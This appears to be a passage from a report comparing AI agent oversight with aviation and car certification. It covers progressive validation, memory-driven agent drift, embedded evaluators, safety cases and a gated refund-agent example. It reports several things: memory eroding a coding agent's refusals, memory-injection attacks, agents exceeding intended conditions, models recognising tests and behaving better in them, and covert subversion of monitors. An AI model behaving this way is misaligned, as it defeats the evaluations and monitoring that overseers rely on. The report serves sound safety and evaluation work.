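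Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years by not changing its design significantly, while a competitor that launches the same tool in January 2028 must meet them. The exemption spares companies from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off major safety improvements.

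### Testing each example before training on it

Machine-learning researchers use "progressive validation" to mean something narrower than staged validation. They test the current model on each new example before training on it. The test is fair because the model has not yet seen the example, and every example can be used for both testing and training.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and John Langford analysed the method in *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999). The usual alternative is a hold-out test, in which developers set some examples aside and never train on them. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the current model gets example *i* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. After *n* examples, the progressive estimate of the error rate is:

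(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) ÷ *n*

This calculation uses five examples with invented figures. The last column gives each model's true error rate, which the developers would not know.

| Model | New examples already used for training | Result on the next example | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | Right | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | Wrong | 40% |
| 4 | 3 | Right | 30% |
| 5 | 4 | Right | 20% |

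The estimate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%, which here equals the average of the true rates. The two will usually differ, but Blum and colleagues showed that the estimate is right on average and in many ways as reliable as a hold-out test of the same size. A hold-out test would have kept all five examples out of training, while these models had trained on an average of two of them.

The guarantee applies to a system that picks one of the five models at random for each new case. Developers normally use the latest model instead. In the table, that model's error rate is much lower than the estimate. But if the first four models had error rates of 30% and the fifth had 80%, the average would still be 40%, and the latest model's error rate would be twice the estimate. Training on the fifth example also produces a sixth model, which nobody has tested.

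The zero-failure formula has the same limitation when versions change. If the fleet in the earlier example drives 276 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its 23 versions were, on average, no deadlier than human drivers. But the average would also be acceptable if 22 versions were perfect and one, possibly the version now on the road, was 23 times as deadly as a human driver.

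Like the zero-failure formula, the mathematics assumes that conditions stay the same, but some systems change their own data. If an intensive-care alarm prompts a nurse to treat a patient in time to prevent an emergency, the records may count the alarm as false. A model retrained on those records would learn not to raise the alarm in similar cases.

Rare disasters are as hard to catch with progressive validation as with test driving. With five examples, the standard margin of error at 95% confidence is 55 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is still about four. The estimate also counts a missed heart attack the same as a harmless false alarm unless developers weight them differently. Progressive validation is therefore an easy way to notice that an ordinary error rate is rising, but it is poorly suited to approving a system whose worst mistakes are rare.

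### AI agents that change through memory

An AI agent's behaviour can change without retraining. Many agents write notes about finished tasks and later retrieve the ones that seem relevant. The model's weights stay fixed, but the notes become part of its input. If an agent retrieves three notes from a store of 1,000, there are about 166 million possible combinations, and a test with an empty store covers none of them.

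*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that when a new task resembles one stored in memory, an agent tends to produce a similar answer. The agent therefore repeats old mistakes and may save them as new examples to follow. Selectively adding and deleting records improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over saving everything.

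A single rewrite of the notes can also undo earlier progress. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) describes an agent that used everyday apps in a simulated environment and rewrote all its notes after each step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no notes. The researchers avoided this drop by adding and editing small entries instead of rewriting everything.

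Memory can weaken an agent's safety training as well as its skill. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues tested a coding agent before and after it had built up a memory of its own work. The share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They tested this agent on only one set of requests, and other agents may change less. But a developer who had approved this agent based on the first figure would have greatly overestimated how often it refused harmful requests in use, even though its weights had not changed.

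Attackers can also cause such changes. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, Dong, Xu and colleagues planted misleading records in agents' memories using only queries. The agents later retrieved those records while answering other users' questions and gave wrong answers.

The legal routes for updates are poorly suited to an agent that changes by adding notes to its memory. The FDA describes automatic updates as modifications to the AI model, and adding notes does not modify the model. The EU's exception for systems that "continue to learn" may cover it, but only if regulators count writing notes as learning. A version number that identifies only the weights would also stay the same as the notes accumulate.

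Rollback is also harder, because restoring an older model leaves the harmful notes in place. Developers need to save dated copies of the memory together with the model, instructions and tools. They also need to know when the harmful notes first appeared, since restoring last week's copy does not help if someone planted the false record a month ago.

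## AI agents: which parts of staged validation transfer

An AI agent's notes, tools and instructions can change after its developer has tested it. Companies still release new agents every few months, and the largest companies do so in stages that resemble those for aircraft and cars. They test a model, let a few people use it, watch what it does and then widen access. The main difference is that each company sets its own criteria for moving to the next stage and judges whether it has met them.

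### How laboratories release an agent

Leading AI laboratories run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Others give the agent a task and some tools, then check whether it deceives its user or goes beyond its instructions. The laboratory usually publishes a summary, called a system card, when it releases the model.

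Companies compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to do most of an AI researcher's work, since a model with that ability could speed up the development of more powerful ones. A laboratory without evidence of a dangerous ability can go ahead with ordinary safeguards, so a weak test makes release easier. By contrast, when engine shutdown rates were used to approve ocean flights, an airline had to stay near airports until it had enough evidence that its engines were reliable.

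Access usually widens from the company's own staff to selected customers and then to the public. The risk begins at the first step, because staff may already be using agents to write code and run experiments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is inadequate for this reason. A model with unintended aims could do damage inside the company long before release, and the danger also depends on how well the company monitors its agents.

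Monitoring software, often another AI model, checks agents' actions and flags suspicious ones. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

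A developer and an outside reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger of its models automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this opinion but not act on it, whereas an FAA specialist who disagrees with a manufacturer about a threshold can hold up the certificate.

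### Who decides, and who can stop a release

| In the United States | New airliner | Driverless car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves release | FAA | Manufacturer, plus the state where it requires a permit | Developer |
| By what standard | Probability limits set by severity | Federal equipment standards and state permit rules | Mostly the developer's own thresholds |
| Who can stop it before release | FAA | A state that requires a permit | Developer |
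| Who can stop it afterwards | FAA | NHTSA and some states | Mainly the developer |

Outside testing of AI models is largely voluntary. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September 2026, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). US legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

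In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would regulate AI more like aviation. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

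The power to block training matters most, because outside experts currently have no equivalent. But the government would also need a standard for when to use it. The FAA had no such standard for grounding planes when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. A waiting period also needs a standard, since 90 days of weak tests prove little. Airlines had to spend a year flying routes up to 120 minutes from a diversion airport before they could move to 180 minutes, and they also had to keep engine shutdowns below a set rate.

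### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work on their premises. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

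The terms of these arrangements differ considerably. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the arrangement at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the OpenAI pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
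|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

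OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

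Publication has caused conflict at both companies. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence that it could not discuss.

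Companies have trade secrets to protect, and Boeing, for example, does not publish its full designs. The public does not have to see confidential evidence about an aircraft because the FAA can refuse a certificate based on it. METR's influence depends mostly on convincing people, which is harder when readers cannot check its reasons. Transluce's agreement partly addresses this because the unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That should help if the committee is willing to overrule OpenAI's managers.

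Independence is also difficult when the company chooses the assessor, a concern experts raised in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

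Outside assessors should face less pressure than Boeing's delegated employees did, but they would be more useful if they could take an unresolved objection to someone with the power to delay a release.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024 several groups of researchers proposed that AI developers write safety cases for their most capable models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, which a hypothetical agent with access to a company's servers can illustrate:

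- **Inability:** the agent is not skilled enough to cause a disaster, even if it tries.
- **Control:** the agent might try, but the safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the agent could cause a disaster but would not do so.
- **Deference:** other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge the agent safe.

Inability is usually the easiest argument to support, because evaluators can give the agent dangerous tasks and see whether it fails. The argument weakens as models become more capable, so developers must rely more on control, which resembles run-time assurance, or on trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is harder to test because it concerns what the agent would do in untested situations.

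Practice has moved some way towards this. Anthropic now writes reports in which it argues for a conclusion about risk, and METR reviews some of them. METR (2026) examined a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR's updated review covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

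OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. Mowshowitz quotes four claims that Apollo will assess there, all concerning subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another. If the monitors cannot detect subversion, a year without a detected attempt is poor evidence that no agent tried. Apollo therefore needs to test the monitors before it relies on that record. Writing the claims out makes this dependence easy to notice, which is a good reason to keep using safety cases even though developers may look mainly for evidence in their favour.

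### Proposals to certify agents

Some researchers want to borrow more directly from certification. Their proposals cover an agent's instructions, its failure rate and the freedom it has earned, but each leaves a large part of the problem unsolved.

#### Complete instructions

Developers cannot trace an AI model's behaviour to written requirements as DO-178C demands. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, proposes applying similar rules to the documents that govern an agent, such as its standing instructions. Each document would have to define success, specify how someone will check for it, and include an expiry condition for the document. "Review outputs before accepting them" would not be enough, because it doesn't specify what the reviewer should look for or do about a mistake.

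The expiry rule comes from DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use during certification. If a tool stays the same but its surroundings change, the company must show that the old approval still applies. If the tool itself changes, the company must qualify it again, though an impact analysis can limit the work. Zietsman wants the same default for agents, so that a new database or refund policy would invalidate the old instructions until someone showed they were still valid.

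Checking an agent's instructions for completeness seems useful and easy. Zietsman reports that 37% of AI governance documents fell below a quality threshold, although the threshold comes from the same research programme. Better instructions would not ensure that the agent follows them, and a complete document can still specify the wrong behaviour, as Boeing's requirements for MCAS did.

#### A certified failure rate

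Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a regulator publicly set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers would then estimate the failure rate without looking inside the model. This separates the political choice of how much risk to accept from the technical work of measuring it.

The RoMA testing method makes many small random changes to an input, such as a camera image. For each changed input, it records how confident the network is in the wrong answer it rates highest. If these scores follow a bell curve (after a mathematical adjustment if necessary), testers can use the curve to estimate how often a score would cross a danger threshold, even if none has done so yet. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes.

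Rare failures lie at the far end of the curve, where a small error in the estimated spread greatly changes the estimated failure rate. Suppose the threshold is 3.72 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to one failure in 10,000. If the true spread is 10% wider than the testers estimated, failures are about 3.6 times as common. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve, for example when a language model's input contains typing errors.

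A related method, gRoMA, averages results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error. That inequality is safe but demanding. To measure an average failure probability to within one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 150 million inputs:

ln(20) ÷ (2 × 0.0001²) ≈ 150 million

RoMA also measures accidental errors, not deliberate attacks. This is a serious gap for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because an attacker will look for the one message that works. Even if testers use another method, it is still worth deciding what error rate is acceptable separately from measuring it, as Levy and Perl do.

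#### Earned autonomy

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe their company's scheme for giving robots permission to work. Each permission covers one robot doing one kind of task at one site, so a robot that has performed well in a warehouse still needs separate permission to work in a nursing home. A robot that learns on site may have less autonomy than one whose software stays fixed. A minor injury or near miss automatically suspends the permission, and a serious injury revokes it.

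For one level of autonomy in a care institution, Eide and Holt require a robot to complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that needs an intervention every 100 hours on average, four times the limit, would still have about a 9% chance of passing a 400-hour trial. Eide and Holt say they have not validated these thresholds in practice. Their rules for withdrawing permission are more valuable than the numbers, because people under commercial pressure may hesitate to withdraw it themselves.

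Similar ideas have wider support. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including employees of large AI companies, contributed to research priorities and guidance for agents after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They endorsed "validated deployment", which means setting criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent based on how much it can do and how sensitive its work is. Amazon's cloud business recommends that agents automatically lose some autonomy after a security event. Even with general agreement on stages, a company still has to decide how many successful tasks justify moving an agent to the next stage.

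### Where the methods fit and where they fail

#### Severity and assurance levels

Engineers can classify an agent's hazards by asking what would happen if each of its actions went wrong. Reading a file may have no safety effect, while deleting the only copy of a hospital's records could be catastrophic. The same model can therefore need light checks in one job and very strict ones in another.

A model's developer often does not know what job an agent will use the model for. Car suppliers face a similar problem when they design a part without knowing which car will use it. ISO 26262 lets them write down their assumptions, which the carmaker must later check. An AI developer could likewise state that its tests covered only reversible actions, and a hospital that wanted the agent to delete records would then have to provide new evidence.

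Assurance levels are harder to transfer because nobody has an equivalent of DO-178C's objectives that makes a language model's mistakes rare enough. But companies can apply strict methods to the ordinary software around the model. A payment limit, for example, takes only a few lines of code, which engineers can test thoroughly, and it works however badly the agent behaves.

#### Open-ended tasks

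A driverless taxi's operational design domain can be a set of streets, but nobody can list the conditions in which a general-purpose agent will operate, because it may get almost any request. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation went beyond the conditions the company had intended.

Limiting what an agent can do is more practical than predicting everything it might read. A refund agent may receive any message a customer can write, but its payment tool can limit refunds to one customer's order and a maximum amount. This works less well for a programming agent that can run its own code, because that single permission allows a huge range of actions. The objection is therefore much stronger for the general agents that laboratories most want to sell than for agents with narrow jobs.

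#### Missing exposure data

ETOPS worked partly because the industry counted both engine shutdowns and engine-hours. Ten harmful deletions by AI agents in 100,000 tasks would be a far higher failure rate than ten in a billion, but there is no public count of agents' tasks comparable to Waymo's mileage.

Companies would also have to agree on what to count. If an agent takes one harmful action in 10,000 and needs 50 actions to finish a task, it does something harmful in about one task in 200. A company could truthfully publish either figure, but the first sounds much safer.

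Incident reporting can begin before anyone settles this. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Incident reports can reveal a new kind of failure, as they did with Waymo and school buses, but regulators also need to know how many tasks agents perform to tell whether agents are becoming safer. They need reports of near misses too, because an agent that tries to delete a database at one company but lacks permission may succeed at another.

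#### Copies that fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of one agent, and a message that misleads one copy may mislead them all. If a second copy of the same model checks an agent's work, it may make the same mistake, just as a mechanic who services both of an aircraft's engines may repeat an error on the second.

A checker built on a different model should help, though the two models may have learned from similar data. Limits on the whole group are more dependable, because no one has to estimate how often the copies will make the same mistake.

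### When the model recognises a test

Unlike an engine, an AI model can sometimes tell from its input that it is being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals related to this awareness, unwanted behaviour became somewhat more common. In joint work, Apollo and OpenAI also found that awareness of evaluation affects how models behave.

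A large test can be almost worthless if the agent can tell it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 99.9% of tests and always behaves well in them, but does something harmful in 1% of real tasks. In 30,000 tests, it would fail to recognise only about 30. The chance that all 30 go well is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The testers would probably see a perfect record and conclude that the harmful rate was below one in 10,000, when it was 100 times higher.

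Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and European regulators later added road tests. An AI model may develop similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

Evidence from real work is the natural equivalent of a road test, which is a strong argument for letting assessors see records of internal use, as Apollo expects to do at OpenAI. Even during real work, though, an agent might notice that a person approves each action and behave differently once nobody does. Small changes in format can also affect behavior. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after such changes, even though the meaning stayed the same.

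### A refund agent, gate by gate

A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The shop gets 1,000 requests a day, 800 of them for $100 or less. It first defines a harmful action as paying someone who is not entitled to a refund, paying the wrong account or refusing a valid claim. It wants fewer than one in 10,000 of the agent's actions to be harmful.

The agent first gives advice, then takes actions that staff approve, and then issues small refunds on its own. A risk team decides whether the agent moves to each new stage, and the team's members do not report to the manager who built the agent.

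| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend a decision on real requests, with no access to payments | Good results on old requests and on staff attempts to trick it | A harmful pattern that engineers cannot explain returns it to development |
| Approved actions | Prepare refunds, each of which a person must approve | 3,000 clean recommendations over at least four weeks, and reviewers who catch all of 30 planted errors | A missed planted error, or a second harmful proposal in 3,000 tasks, returns it to advice |
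| Capped independent actions | Issue refunds of up to $100, with a limit of $4,000 an hour for all copies together | 30,000 clean proposals of the kind it will handle alone | Three harmful actions in a block of 10,000, any payment to the wrong account, or reaching the hourly limit returns it to approved actions |

#### From advice to approved actions

Staff decide each request before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it cannot influence them. The risk team then examines every disagreement, and a sample of agreements in case the staff and the agent were both wrong. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 recommendations without a harmful one support the claim that fewer than one in 1,000 are harmful.

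That would be too high for independent payments, but a person will check each one. Reviewers who catch all 30 planted errors probably miss fewer than 10%. If their mistakes are independent of the agent's, fewer than about one action in 10,000 will be harmful:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The agent and the reviewer may not fail independently, because a clever fraud can deceive both. After weeks of correct proposals, reviewers may also stop paying attention, as Uber's test driver did. The shop therefore keeps planting errors throughout this stage.

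#### From approved to independent actions

The shop now needs about 30,000 tasks without a mistake to show that the agent's own mistake rate is below one in 10,000. At 800 suitable requests a day, this takes about 38 days. The shop counts mistakes in what the agent proposed even if reviewers corrected them, much as Waymo simulates what its car would have done if the operator had not taken over.

Those tasks also have to be representative. Ten thousand complaints about the same faulty kettle do not count as 10,000 separate tests, and performance in a quiet month is weak evidence of performance during the Christmas rush. Staff keep trying new frauds on the agent, because a clean record with last month's customers does not show how it will handle future fraud attempts. The agent gets the same instructions and tools in both stages, so it cannot tell from them whether a person will check its work.

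A test that allows one harmful proposal would need about 47,000 tasks. The shop has to choose between the two tests beforehand, because switching after a failure makes it easier to pass by luck. If engineers change the agent to correct a mistake, the count starts again.

#### Keeping the permission

At 800 actions a day, an agent that just meets the target would take a harmful action about every 12 days. Withdrawing permission after each one would repeatedly send even an acceptable agent back to an earlier stage. If permission is instead withdrawn after the third harmful action in a block of 10,000 actions, an agent exactly at the target has about an 8% chance of losing permission in a given block, while an agent with five times the rate of harmful actions has an 88% chance.

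The shop can apply this rule only if it finds the agent's mistakes. Customers will complain about a refund that never arrived, but few will report one they did not deserve. At first, staff therefore check every decision within a day of the agent acting on it. If they checked only 5%, they would examine 40 decisions a day and need about two years to check 30,000.

If many copies make the same mistake at once, the hourly limit caps the loss at $4,000 an hour, and the agent stops until someone has investigated. The same target of one in 10,000 would be reckless for an agent that could send a million dollars at a time.

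A new model, tool or refund policy also returns the agent to the approved-actions stage, unless the risk team can show that the old evidence still applies. The team freezes the agent's memory during the 30,000-task test and treats later additions as changes. If the supplier replaced the model every month, the agent would never complete the 38 days, so the shop needs a contract that lets it keep running the approved version while it tests the next.
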